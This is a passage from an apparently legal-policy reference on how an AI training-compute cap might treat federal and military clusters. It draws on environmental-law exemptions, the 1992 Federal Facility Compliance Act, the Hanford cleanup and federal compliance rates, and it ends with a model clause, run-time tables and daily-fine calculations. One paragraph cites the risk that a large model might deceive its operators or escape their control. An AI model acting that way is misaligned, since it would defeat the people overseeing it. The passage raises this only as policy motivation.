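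The exemption lasted much longer than a year. The White House (2002) renewed it on the same terms as the 1995 order, as it had in 1998, 1999 and 2001, and did so again in 2003. The yearly limit did not lead any of these Presidents to narrow the exemption, which is understandable because the aircraft were still just as secret. So an annual deadline is a weak check if the reason for the exemption does not change.

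The state secrets privilege defeated the workers' suit at Groom Lake. The exemption clause did little damage, since it was narrow and EPA could still inspect. A compute cap would be exposed to the same privilege. A citizen who sued over a run on a classified cluster would have to prove how large it was, and the Energy Secretary could invoke the privilege to keep the job logs out of court without involving the President.

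A drafter who wants to limit the state secrets privilege should name it in the statute. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act left the privilege intact, even though the act lets judges examine secret material in private, partly because it never mentions the privilege. A compute law could state that, despite the privilege, a judge may examine the logs in private and rule on the size of the run. Whether Congress can go that far is unsettled, since the government argues that the privilege rests partly on the Constitution. For classified runs, giving the logs to the regulator's cleared inspectors is safer than relying on plaintiffs in open court.

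### Leaving things out by definition

Congress can also shield the military without presidential action by defining what a law regulates so that military property falls outside it. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 did this for ships, according to EPA's summary. Waste on a Navy ship is exempt from RCRA until the crew moves it ashore. The exemption also ends if the waste stays aboard for more than 90 days after the Navy puts the ship in reserve, or if the crew moves it to another public vessel in American waters and it stays there for more than 90 days. The Navy has no form to file and nothing to renew, but the 90-day limits stop it from using old ships to store waste indefinitely.

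When a soldier fires a shell on a range and leaves the fragments in the ground, the Army could be using a weapon or disposing of waste. Congress gave EPA two years to consult the Defense Secretary and state officials and write regulations on when munitions become hazardous waste. EPA finished in February 1997, more than two years late. Under its rule, a munition that troops use for its intended purpose, including in training and weapons tests, is not waste. The rule permanently excludes much of what happens on a firing range, and no President has to justify the exclusion to Congress.

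The air and water laws contain a third mechanism, which lets the President issue regulations exempting whole classes of weapons, vehicles and equipment if he finds this to be in the paramount interest of the United States. The armed forces must own or operate the property, and it must be "uniquely military in nature". The President must reconsider the regulations every three years. The water law also allows exemptions for vessels and for access to the exempted property.

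Those words would do little to exempt the government's largest computers. El Capitan belongs to the Energy Department, which is not one of the armed forces, and its chips are not uniquely military, since AMD sells closely related ones to commercial data centres. The computing capacity the Pentagon rents is commercial by design. A drafter who copied the phrase would probably exempt the processors in a missile or a fighter, which nobody uses to train large models. That might be a good result, because it would keep the regulator away from combat equipment without weakening the cap. But the Defense Department would ask for "uniquely military" to describe the model instead of the machine. A large language model becomes military only when someone decides to use it that way, so that wording would let the agency decide which models are exempt.

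### What the Pentagon asked for

In 2002 the Defense Department asked Congress to loosen six environmental laws. It said the laws were restricting training as development and protected species encroached on its ranges. It argued that the existing exemptions did not help enough because they suited a crisis at one site, whereas troops train at hundreds of ranges every day. Critics replied that the President could already exempt any range that needed it and had hardly ever done so.

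Congress gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted on wildlife. In December 2002 it allowed unintentional killing of migratory birds during military readiness exercises. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act had no exemption clause, and a federal judge had just ruled that the Navy was violating it by bombing an island in the Pacific. In 2003 Congress let a base's conservation plan take the place of protected habitat for endangered species. It also narrowed the definition of harassment in the Marine Mammal Protection Act and let the Defense Secretary exempt military activities from that act for up to two years at a time.

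Congress refused to change the air, waste and cleanup laws, although the Defense Department asked for several years. GAO reported in 2008 that complying with environmental laws had delayed or altered some exercises, but that the department's own readiness data did not show the laws hampering overall readiness. It also found that the department had not made a sound case for the remaining exemptions. These findings matter because the department had six years and a strong incentive to produce the evidence.

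How often the government uses an exemption seems to depend on who has the power to grant it. The Defense Department exempted Navy sonar training from the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 2006, and again in January 2007 for two years, the maximum the law allows. The Endangered Species Act goes further by requiring the committee of senior officials that decides on exemptions to grant any that the Defense Secretary finds necessary for national security. One agency's use of one clause is thin evidence, but a compute statute should still reserve the decision for the President and forbid him to delegate it.

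### Exemptions in 2025 and 2026

Use of the clauses has increased. On 20 April 2026 Trump (2026), in *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations*, exempted fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from water pollution requirements for a year. The determination names a pending lawsuit about parts of the training, *Oregon Natural Desert Association v. Meink*. It does not settle whether the Air Force would need water permits without the exemption, much as the Groom Lake orders did not settle whether RCRA required disclosure.

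Trump's exemption is much broader than Clinton's for Groom Lake, which excused one base from one kind of disclosure. It excused an activity across three states from federal, state and local requirements, and from the "process and sanctions" by which courts and regulators enforce them. The statute lets a President exempt an "effluent source", and it is doubtful that fighter training in three states is a single source. A court that read the statute as literally as the court in the Fort Allen case did might hold that it is not.

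The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as a matter of combat readiness and adds that the Air Force will still meet "the toughest Federal standards". Those are presumably the standards for new sources and toxic pollutants, which the President had no power to waive and which the order expressly leaves in force. Congress can therefore preserve a duty by barring the President from waiving it, even if he wants to remove the others.

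Private industry has received far more exemptions. The Clean Air Act's clause on hazardous pollutants lets the President exempt any stationary source, whoever owns it. No President appears to have used it before 2025. That March, EPA set up an email address where companies could apply, and in April Trump gave dozens of coal-fired power plants two more years to meet a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. He granted exemptions to chemical makers, medical sterilising plants and taconite ore processors in July, and to other industries in the autumn. He found that the technology to comply was unavailable and that national security required the exemptions. Environmental groups sued, pointing out that many plants already met the standards.

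That episode suggests that the clause should limit both what can be exempted and on what grounds. If a compute cap let the President exempt "any cluster", AI companies would be the first to apply, and each could say that its next model mattered to national security. A clause limited to training runs that a federal agency directs and pays for would be harder to use for commercial runs, although a defence contract could still bring one under the exemption. The clause should therefore also bar developers from selling or releasing models trained under an exemption.

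### The case for exempting the military

Supporters of a broad exemption can argue that if China's army trains a model above the cap, an American army that obeys the cap may face weapons, cyberattacks or intelligence analysis that it cannot match. No treaty with working verification prevents China from doing this. The conflict with military needs was less severe in environmental law, because a weapons plant can handle its solvents properly and still build the same bomb.

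A site-by-site exemption with a published notice would also reveal to a rival when and roughly where the United States was starting an unusually large run, which a standing exemption would not. The mosaic theory from Groom Lake, under which harmless facts can together reveal a secret, applies well to a machine whose size is already public.

The risk of a constitutional conflict is another reason to draft the exemption broadly. The President commands the armed forces, and in a war he might ignore a cap that he thought endangered them. A court would probably side with Congress, since a President's power is weakest when he defies an explicit statute. But a judge is unlikely to halt a wartime programme while the case goes on. The D.C. Circuit once held that an underground nuclear test was subject to environmental review, had serious doubts about the government's study, and still refused to stop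 the test. A broad exemption would avoid a conflict in which the cap might go unenforced, and the first such failure could make later violations easier.

### The case against

The danger a cap addresses, that a very large model might deceive its operators or escape their control, also exists in a weapons laboratory, where fewer outsiders would notice. Supporters of the exemption who cite China assume that the Pentagon can control what it builds. Someone who doubts that will see an exempt military training run as the most dangerous kind, because it would have the largest budget, the greatest secrecy and a plan to connect the model to weapons. Someone who thinks the main risk is misuse by criminals or rival states will find the exemption sensible. The drafter cannot settle that disagreement, but the choice of exemption depends on it more than on any point of environmental law.

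There is also a practical objection to exempting the military from a cap, and it holds however dangerous the models are. The exemption would move work into the military. Companies that could not train above the limit for themselves would offer to do so for the Pentagon, and would keep the staff, the methods and perhaps a claim on the model. Other countries would have little reason to bind their own companies if the American government exempted its armed forces.

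The record of environmental exemptions is weaker evidence for a narrow exemption power than it looks. Presidents rarely used the exemptions, and GAO was unconvinced that the military needed more. But agencies could usually comply with pollution law by spending money, and for decades they could violate it without paying much. Under a working cap on compute, agencies could do neither.

### Site, category or exclusion

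Take a run of 3 × 10^26 operations at Los Alamos, for weapons design, under a cap of 10^26.

If exemptions were granted by site and by year, the President would have to sign an order naming the laboratory's cluster and answer for it, and Congress would be told. But the order would also allow a great deal of other computing. A machine that performs 10^20 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^27 in a year, enough for some thirty runs at the level of the cap. The Air Force's fighters will have to comply again when their water exemption expires in April 2027, but a laboratory would keep the models it had trained under a compute exemption after that exemption expired.

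A categorical exemption would cover the run if regulations had listed weapons design as an exempt use. The President would not have to sign each exemption, and the government would disclose less. But the laboratory would decide whether its own run fit the category, and a model trained on weapons data may be just as able to write malicious software. The three-year review in the air and water laws is too slow to correct a bad category, since a model that is state of the art today may be ordinary in three years.

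A total exclusion would take the training run outside the law. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, but a system that later moves to civilian use comes back under the Act. This works tolerably well for rules about how people use a system, but a cap on training would apply too late, because the computation would already be finished. Under a total exclusion, the regulator would also lose its right to enter the building, so it could not check that the work was military.

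The site-based clause is the best starting point of the three, but what it covers and when it expires have to change. The order should name one model and a maximum number of operations, and it should lapse when the run reaches that number or after ninety days, whichever comes first. An order for Los Alamos would cover only its run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The President could sign another order, but each would cover something specific that a committee could ask about.

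Several parts of the environmental clauses can then do the rest of the work:

- **A floor:** The exemption should lift the limit on computation and leave the duties to report, admit cleared inspectors and secure the model, just as no President can waive the standards for toxic water pollutants.
- **A ceiling:** Above some multiple of the cap, perhaps ten times, only Congress should be able to give permission.
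- **A separate rule for secrecy:** The President should be able to keep a notice classified without also lifting the cap. Clinton's order shows that the two can come apart.
- **Private notice:** The order and its reasons should go to the relevant committees and the regulator before the run begins, in classified form if necessary.

The ceiling is the hardest of these to defend to the Pentagon. A President who believed a rival was about to overtake the United States would have to persuade Congress to vote, possibly within days and partly in closed session. If Congress was unwilling, the ceiling would hold against the military's own judgement. That is the purpose of the ceiling for people who fear the largest runs whoever conducts them, but it is also the strongest reason for people who fear losing a war to reject the clause. A drafter could soften the ceiling by allowing a single emergency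 run above it, with the model locked afterwards until Congress votes. The laboratory could finish the training but could not use the model before the vote, so the compromise would help only against a threat that leaves Congress time to act.

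## Transition periods and the compliance record

Federal agencies facing a new law usually want time to comply as well as exemptions. For three years, the FFCA barred states from fining the Energy Department for one very common violation. After that, the department could still avoid those fines as long as it kept to an approved schedule. Agencies will also ask for time to comply with a compute cap.

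### The bargain behind the 1992 Act

Few members of Congress voted against letting states fine federal polluters. The House passed one bill by 380 to 39 in 1989 and a second by voice vote in June 1991. Senators worried about the Energy and Defense Departments' objections then filibustered. The Senate voted 85 to 14 to end debate and passed its version by 94 to 3 a week later, on 24 October 1991. Percival calls the idea behind these votes, that pollution law should treat public and private sites alike, "politically irresistible".

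The two departments still got much of what they wanted. They argued that their sites produced so many kinds of hazardous waste that they could not fully comply with RCRA, and that nobody had the technology to treat many of their radioactive wastes safely. President Bush's administration threatened a veto. The Senate appeared to have the votes to override one, but by September 1992 Congress had not overridden a single Bush veto and the session was nearly over. Because of the Supreme Court's ruling in the Ohio case, the departments would win if the bill failed.

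Senate Majority Leader George Mitchell said he would have been comfortable with a simple clarification that immunity was waived, but by his count Congress gave the agencies special treatment in four areas. Two were presumably the rules for Navy ships and munitions. A third let federal sewage plants use an exclusion that city plants already had, which exempts hazardous waste mixed with household sewage from RCRA if it meets certain conditions. The negotiators wrote in the conference report, which EPA reproduces, that they were not endorsing this exclusion and that some considered it poor policy.

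The fourth concession, on mixed waste, was the largest.

### Three years for mixed waste

Mixed waste is hazardous waste that also contains radioactive material covered by the Atomic Energy Act. RCRA lets a site store waste banned from landfill only while preparing to treat it, and EPA limits that storage to a year. If no plant can treat the waste, the site breaks the rule after a year, however carefully it stores the drums. The departments were therefore right that compliance was impossible for this waste. But Congress had passed the storage rule in 1984, and compliance was impossible partly because the Energy Department had not built the treatment plants.

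The House bill gave no extra time. The Senate bill would have suspended the storage rule until the end of 1993 where treatment was unavailable, with extensions possible until July 1997. The final Act left the rule in force and delayed only the new fines, until October 1995. Storing the waste in violation of the rule therefore remained illegal, and a state could still ask a judge for an injunction. The delay protected a site only if it met every other requirement for the same waste.

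The Energy Department had told Congress that three years was both necessary and adequate. That was time to write plans and get them approved, and treating the waste would take much longer. Under the Federal Facility Compliance Act, each site's plan had to cover two situations:

- **A treatment exists:** The plan had to give dates for permit applications, contracts, construction, testing and the start of operations, and for working through the backlog.
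- **No treatment exists:** The plan had to give dates for finding and developing one, and say how much money that would take.

If the state where a site was located had legal authority to regulate mixed waste, it had six months to approve, change or reject the plan. Otherwise EPA decided. Whichever of them approved the plan then had to issue an order requiring the department to follow it. The department counted about 33 sites in 15 states, and most of those states had that authority, so at most sites the official who approved the schedule did not work for the President.

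Since October 1995, the Energy Department has been exempt from fines for storing mixed waste too long, provided it complies with both the plan and the order. It can be fined for missing a date in the plan. The exemption covers only the Energy Department, so a Navy shipyard storing the same kind of waste has been open to fines since the three years ran out.

The trade was reasonable because it replaced a rule nobody could meet with dates that someone outside the department had agreed to. Its weakness is that the department wrote the first draft and knew far more about the technology than the state did. Later revisions go through the same approval process, so a date can move whenever the state accepts that it must.

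The Act handled earlier agreements less well. Hanford, Rocky Flats and Savannah River already had agreements or orders governing their mixed waste, and the new fines applied to those at once, while sites with no agreement or order got a three-year grace period. If a compute statute did the same, agencies that expected it would have a reason to avoid signing agreements beforehand.

### Hanford's schedule

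In May 1989 the Energy Department, EPA and Washington State agreed on a timetable for cleaning up Hanford, the former plutonium site. The timetable covered building a plant to treat the most dangerous waste before it was sealed in glass. On 30 January 1991 the department announced that construction would slip by one to two years, because it was not sure it could move the waste safely to the $1.5 billion plant. State officials were furious. Percival describes a similar dispute over the cleanup at Fernald, and says agencies often went back on such agreements or missed their deadlines.

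Under the first schedule, the Hanford plant was to begin turning tank waste into glass before 2000. Washington State sued over missed deadlines in 2008, a consent decree followed in 2010, and a federal judge reset the dates in 2016. The plant began making glass in October 2025, starting with the less radioactive waste. Treatment of the most dangerous waste is not due until the 2030s.

Fines did not keep the Hanford cleanup on schedule, and they probably could not have. The engineering was difficult, the Department of Energy changed the design more than once, and a state that wants a plant built gains little by taking money from the agency building it. But the enforceable deadlines kept the state in the negotiations, because the department had to ask Washington State or a judge for each extension and give something in return.

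The department lost little by waiting, since the waste stayed in its tanks and the risk fell mostly on people near the Columbia River.

### Fines since the Act

New Mexico has sought the largest penalty of any state under the new powers. In February 2014 a waste drum from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in the state's salt beds, and the plant closed for almost three years. The state proposed about $54 million in penalties against the Energy Department and its contractors, more than 11,000 times the average that states had sought from federal sites before the Act. The parties settled in 2016 for about $74 million of projects, including repairs to the roads that waste trucks use.

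An agency that has lost its immunity from fines can still argue that the law does not cover its conduct, as the Air Force did in New Mexico. The state wanted the Air Force to deal with chemicals from firefighting foam under its hazardous waste permit for Cannon Air Force Base. In 2019 the Air Force sued over the permit, arguing that it covered substances that were not hazardous waste.

EPA's own penalties are ordinary in size. EPA's *Federal Facilities FY 2022 Annual Results* describes a $206,811 penalty for an Air Force station on Shemya Island, Alaska, that began accumulating hazardous waste without a storage permit in 2017 and built up more than 55,000 pounds. The station did not fully comply with the settlement, so EPA issued a notice of violation. The Army Corps of Engineers agreed to pay $60,191 over training, inspections and a missing report at a water treatment works in Washington,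 D.C.

Some sites break the rules for years. At a Postal Service centre in Washington State, inspectors found badly stored or identified waste on visits in 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024, according to FedCenter, a government website on environmental compliance. The Postal Service corrected the urgent violations only after the 2024 visit. The Air Force's penalty came five years after its violation began, and a compute regulator that moved this slowly would be fining agencies for models they had already replaced.

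### The compliance rates

As evidence that the Act worked, EPA usually cites the percentage of federal sites inspected in a given year that had no significant violations, the most serious level it records, of the hazardous waste rules. FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage* reports that this rate was 44 percent in 1993, 88 percent in 1998 and about 90 percent in 2018.

The first of those numbers is doubtful. *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance* (Siegel 2004) quotes an EPA report that put the 1993 rate at 55 percent and the 2002 rate at 94 percent. EarthVision Environmental News' *Federal Facilities Get Compliance Report Card* (2000) summarizes an earlier EPA report and gives a rise of "about 33 percent" from 1993 to 1998. If that means percentage points, it fits a rise from 55 to 88 percent. EPA may have later recalculated the early figure using a different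 set of sites. The improvement to 1998 was therefore either 33 or 44 points, and it had more or less stopped by 2002.

The table puts the waste law beside three others. Government Executive (2000) supplies the 1998 rates.

| Law | 1993 | 1998 | Later | Fines on federal sites for past violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste (RCRA) | 55% or 44% | 88.2% | 94% in 2002, about 90% in 2018 | Yes, since October 1992 |
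| Clean water | 94.2% | 61.5% | 52% in 2001 | No |
| Clean air | 84 to 90% | 88.9% | Not found | EPA's power disputed until 1997; states' power varies by court |
| Toxic substances | Not found; low point in 1994 | 100% | Not found | No general waiver |

No source newer than 2018 gives a compliance rate for hazardous waste at federal sites. EPA's results for 2022 list cases instead. Recent violation counts would need careful interpretation anyway, because inspectors have been making fewer visits. *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, from EDGI, a network of researchers who track EPA, reports that the number of RCRA inspections from late January to November 2025 was the second lowest in twenty years.

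There is also no good current comparison with private industry. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that EPA and the states inspected 5,499 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661 of them, or 85 percent. That figure covers all owners and counts any violation, however small, so it does not show that federal sites do better. It also illustrates how much a compliance rate depends on what counts as a violation.

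### Did the Act cause the gain?

The compliance record appears to support the Act. Between 1993 and 1998, hazardous waste compliance rose by at least 33 percentage points, while clean water compliance fell by almost the same amount. Federal agencies ran both kinds of site, but Congress had allowed fines for past violations only under the hazardous waste law. Siegel cites the trade publication *Inside EPA*, which suggested that the lack of a waiver for such fines and a drop in inspections both contributed to the poor water record.

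But the missing waiver cannot explain the fall, because the water law allowed no such fines in 1993 either, when the compliance rate was 94 percent. At most it might explain why water compliance failed to improve. Part of the fall also came from a change in counting, since by 1998 EPA was tracking more categories of water violation.

The water figures also cover few sites. Government Executive reports that six Energy Department facilities were out of compliance in 1998, and the department's compliance rate of 57.1 percent implies only 14 facilities in all. One more compliant site would have raised that rate by seven points. The Department of Defense reported that 94 percent of its wastewater systems met their permits in 2001, when EPA's rate for all federal sites was 52 percent. Its *FY02 Annual Report to Congress* explains that EPA counts only major permits, while the Pentagon counts all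 its systems. The Pentagon's figure is self-reported, but it covers 2,944 systems, and EPA's 52 percent is not a reliable measure of federal wastewater systems in general.

The baseline for waste is no better. EPA began measuring in 1993, after the Act had passed, so no earlier figure uses the same method. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* found in 1986 that more than half of the federal sites cited for violations were still out of compliance at least six months later, but this does not show how many sites were in violation overall. Another GAO report found that in an average quarter of fiscal years 1986 and 1987, 20 percent of 150 major federal sites were out of compliance, twice the rate for other industrial sites. Those are probably the water figures behind Justice White's remark in the Ohio case that federal sites broke the water law twice as often as private ones, so they can't serve as a baseline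 for waste.

The Act may also have lowered the 1993 compliance rate. It required a one-time groundwater evaluation at each site's first inspection after October 1992, and GAO's *New Approach Needed to Manage RCRA* had found widespread groundwater monitoring violations at both private and government sites. If inspectors checked groundwater monitoring most closely in the first year, recorded compliance would have improved afterwards even if no site had changed. Nobody seems to have tested this.

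The mixed waste shield could have had a similar effect. If EPA stopped recording a serious violation once a site had an approved plan, some of the improvement in the compliance record at Energy Department sites came from the change in legal status rather than from physical changes at the sites.

Higher funding is the usual rival explanation. The first Bush administration asked for $5.5 billion to decontaminate the nuclear weapons complex in fiscal year 1993, far more than the department had spent in the late 1980s. But the big increase came before EPA's first measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Cleanup and Environmental Programs* puts the department's defence waste and cleanup funding at $5.72 billion for 2000 and $6.12 billion for 2001, no real growth on the 1993 request after inflation. The money could still have helped as projects that began around 1990 were finished.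 Siegel also says that site managers find it hard to get funds without "a clear regulatory driver". If he is right, the power to fine caused some of the spending.

There are two more reasons not to give fines too much credit for compliance. Compliance with the Toxic Substances Control Act reached 100 percent in the mid-1990s without a general waiver. EPA also says that serious water violations at federal sites fell by 64 percent between 2018 and 2022, under a law that still allows no fines for past violations. It attributes the drop to outreach and compliance agreements.

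The Act probably helped improve compliance, since the improvement came soon afterward and the inspections, orders and fines it brought all encouraged agencies to comply. Nobody knows how much the fines alone contributed. A drafter defending penalties for agencies should therefore rely on the argument that equal rules need equal enforcement, and treat the jump from 44 to 88 as weak support.

### Phasing in a compute cap

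The Energy Department's waste drums already existed in 1992, and no order could get rid of them immediately. By contrast, a laboratory can comply with a compute cap by not starting a new training run, which takes no technology, construction or money. An agency might say it cannot do its job without the run, but that is an argument for a signed presidential exemption.

A three-year delay on fines would also do far more damage to a compute cap than it did to waste law. At 10^20 operations a second, one cluster could complete more than ninety training runs of 10^26 operations in that time, and the agency would keep the models. Laboratories that knew the start date for fines would schedule their largest runs before it. For new runs, the cap and its penalties should apply from the day the President signs the law.

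Some things will exist on that day, however, and they need different treatment.

If a run is half finished, the laboratory can pause it at the last saved copy. It should then have to declare the operations used so far and either stop at the cap or seek an exemption. Whether a customer who has paid for time on Lux is owed a refund depends on its contract.

The laboratory may also hold models that it trained above the cap when that was legal. These are the closest equivalent to the drums, and a plan-based shield fits them well. The laboratory lists the models, proposes how to secure them and agrees not to train them further. The regulator then approves the plan and issues an order, and no one can penalise the laboratory for keeping the models while it complies.

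Monitoring equipment poses the same problem as the waste that nobody could treat. Until somebody tests the power detectors on chips like El Capitan's, a laboratory told to install them at once could truthfully answer that it was impossible. A plan with dates for testing and installing them makes sense, but Hanford's record suggests that the dates would probably slip. Until the equipment works, the laboratory should start no run near the cap unless cleared inspectors are in the building to check the count. Managers who want those runs would then have a reason to get the equipment working.

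If a bill draws a veto threat, its sponsors will have to concede something. They would lose little by allowing more time to comply on old models and monitoring, but much more by allowing it on new runs.

Congress should also order a count before any of this begins. The regulator should spend the first months recording how many large runs government and private clusters carried out in the previous year, using the cap's definitions, so that people can later tell whether the law changed anything. Because only a dozen or so government clusters matter, the regulator should publish a list of individual runs, by name where secrecy allows, rather than percentages.

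## A model clause tested on a laboratory cluster

The clause below was written for this reference as an illustration and comes from no bill or treaty. It closely copies environmental law, including a fine for each day of violation and sixty days' notice before a private suit, although those two terms suit pollution better than computing. "The limit" stands for whatever number of operations Congress picks, and the tests use 10^24 and 10^26.

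| Part | Wording | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | No person shall train an AI model with more operations than the limit, counting all computation that goes into the model on any cluster. Federal agencies shall be subject to, and comply with, all requirements of this Act, substantive and procedural, including those on registers, reports, inspections, fees and orders to pause. | RCRA, 1976 |
| Person | "Person" includes every department, agency and instrumentality in all three branches of the federal government, in every section of this Act, including the section on penalties. | Clean Air Act, 1977; FFCA, 1992 |
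| Operators | This Act binds whoever owns a cluster, whoever operates it and whoever directs the run. An agency's instruction is no defence, and no agency may reimburse a contractor's fine. | EPA's permit rules for waste sites with separate owners and operators |
| Penalties | Anyone who violates this Act owes up to $25,000 for each day of violation, whether the fine is punitive or coercive and whether the violation is past or continuing. The United States expressly waives its immunity from these fines. | FFCA, 1992 |
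| Enforcers | The regulator may fine any person, including a federal agency, and order it to comply. A State with an approved programme may do the same. Any injured person may sue sixty days after giving notice. | RCRA's federal orders, state programmes and citizen suits |
| Exemption | The President may exempt a government cluster from this Act for a year at a time if the paramount interest of the United States requires it, and shall report all exemptions to Congress each January. | RCRA and the Clean Air Act |

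The model clause's definition of "person" differs from the Clean Air Act's in one way, by leaving out any "officer, agent, or employee" of a federal agency, wording the Office of Legal Counsel quotes in its 1997 opinion. Adding "agent" might help to reach a laboratory contractor, but the clause's wording on operators already names contractors. Adding "employee" would make the technician who submits a computing job liable for civil fines. The reference to three branches follows RCRA's clause in the U.S. Code and would cover a machine at the Library of Congress, for example.

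### How long a run takes

The time a cluster needs to reach a cap is:

time = cap ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for other chips to finish.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs at 35 percent utilisation. It performs 8.75 × 10^18 operations a second, so it reaches 10^24 operations in about 32 hours and 10^26 in about 132 days. These values are close to those planned for Equinox at Argonne.

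Lux, at Oak Ridge, is already running, so its figures are firmer. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* estimates that it has roughly 4,030 GPUs by dividing the machine's peak speed in high-precision arithmetic by one chip's. AMD rates the chip at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 5 × 10^15 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but often good enough for training.

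| | Assumed cluster | Lux, 16-bit | Lux, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 4,030 | 4,030 |
| Top speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Real speed of the cluster (FLOP per second) | 8.75 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 7.1 × 10^18 |
| Time to 10^24 | 32 hours | 79 hours | 39 hours |
| Time to 10^26 | 132 days | 328 days | 164 days |

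Planning should use the 8-bit column, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts 8-bit operations in full and a laboratory in a hurry would use them. The 35 percent is an assumption. TechRadar calculates that Lux reached about 70 percent of its peak on the benchmark behind the TOP500 list. AI training usually reaches a lower percentage, but a team that matched 70 percent would reach 10^24 operations in under 20 hours.

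A cap of 10^26 operations would hardly limit anyone on Lux. At 35 percent of peak speed, an 8-bit run of that size needs about 2 million node-hours. The Genesis Mission's half of the machine provides only 1.75 million a year, as does the half for paying partners and AMD. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 20,000 node-hours, roughly a ninth of the smallest block a partner can buy.

Bigger machines would change this. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Argonne wants to build a centre with 100,000 GPUs on the laboratory's grounds. At the assumed speed per chip, the centre would reach 10^24 in a little over three hours and 10^26 in thirteen days. Argonne expects private investors to provide at least $6 billion in the first eighteen months, and it has asked for ideas on how to govern the centre. The wording on operators should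 cover whatever arrangement results, because it binds the owner, the operator and the customer.

### The daily fine and the sixty-day notice

The $25,000 is the Clean Air Act's maximum fine for each day of violation, as the Office of Legal Counsel gave it in 1997. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled it. *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), now lists $59,114 a day for fines imposed by EPA and $124,426 a day for fines imposed by a court. RCRA's highest daily fine is also $124,426. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but the 2025 amounts still apply in 2026. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, explained in a memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, that a government shutdown had kept statisticians from producing the October 2025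 price index and that the law allows no substitute.

The table counts each 24-hour period, or part of one, from the start of an 8-bit run on Lux as one day of violation.

| Daily fine | Run of 10^24 (39 hours, two days) | Run of 10^26 (164 days and a few hours, 165 days) |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000, the 1997 maximum | $50,000 | $4.1 million |
| $59,114, imposed by EPA today | $118,228 | $472,901, the usual ceiling for one case |
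| $124,426, imposed by a court today | $248,852 | $20.5 million |

The fines EPA can impose on its own reach their cap after eight days, and EPA needs the Attorney General's agreement to exceed it. A federal regulator cannot collect the amounts in the last row from another agency, because the Justice Department will not bring the suit.

Even the highest of these fines would be less than the cost of the computing. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the smaller run would cost about $317,000.

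The fine could be even smaller than these amounts, because under the duty as written, a run becomes illegal only when it passes the limit. If Lux trained a model with 1.1 × 10^24 operations under a cap of 10^24, the run would take 43 hours and would be illegal only for the last four, so the agency could argue that it owed one day's fine. The fine would also take time to become final. The Clean Air Act entitles an agency to a formal hearing first, and the Office of Legal Counsel noted that the agency may consult the head of EPA as well.

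Private plaintiffs would do no better. Even if a neighbour of the laboratory learned of the run in its first minute and gave notice at once, the run would reach 10^24 operations more than 58 days before the neighbour could sue. Within the notice period, Lux could complete thirty-six such runs, one after another, and Argonne's planned centre could complete four runs of 10^26 operations.

This first version of the clause does not enforce a cap of 10^24 on Lux. The waiver works as Congress intended in 1992 and the agency pays its fine, but the agency still keeps the model.

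### Permission before training

The first repair is to make starting without permission the violation. Two sentences added to the duty would do it:

> No person shall start a run that may exceed one-hundredth of the limit without a licence stating the run's maximum. The regulator may not license a run above the limit.

The precedent is the Clean Water Act's discharge permit. The one-hundredth figure comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which sets the approval threshold at that fraction of the ban threshold.

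An unlicensed run is then illegal from its first operation, which gives an enforcer time to act on the larger runs. If the assumed cluster began an unlicensed run towards 10^26 operations, a plaintiff who gave notice on the first day could sue on day 60. The run would be at about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, more than two months from the limit. Under the original wording, the plaintiff would have had no violation to allege until day 132.

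The burden falls on ordinary science. Lux performs 10^22 operations in 24 minutes at 8-bit speed. According to TechRadar, one project with time on the machine produces custom AI models for tasks such as designing 3D-printed alloys, and it might cross the threshold many times a month. A licence for each project would be more workable than a licence for each run. Oak Ridge National Laboratory sells time to outside projects for between six months and five years, so one application could cover all the runs planned for the next six months, with a limit for each model. Below the limit, the licence could also take effect automatically if the regulator had not answered within fourteen days, so that a slow or understaffed regulator could not hold up research for longer.

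### Automatic stops

A laboratory could ignore its licence, and a 39-hour run leaves little time for anyone to notice. A third new sentence would therefore require the operator's software to halt each run at its licensed maximum.

Lux runs its jobs through two standard scheduling programs, Slurm and Kubernetes. These allot machines and time but do not count operations, so somebody has to convert machine time into operations. A Lux node has eight GPUs and performs at most 4 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second, so an 8-bit run needs at least about 6,900 node-hours to pass 10^24 operations, or fourteen hours on the whole machine.

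A halt at 6,900 node-hours would keep the run within the limit even at top speed, but it will usually come early. At 35 percent utilisation the run would have done only 3.5 × 10^23 operations. The laboratory would then show inspectors the true count and get permission for the rest. If every later halt also assumed top speed, it would take seven halts to bring the run within 5 percent of the limit, which would frustrate the people running it. Basing the halt on 35 percent from the start would avoid these interruptions, but a team that reached 50 percent would be over the limit, at 1.4 × 10^24, when the software stopped it. A better rule is to base the first halt on top speed and later ones on the speed inspectors measured during the first stretch, plus a margin.

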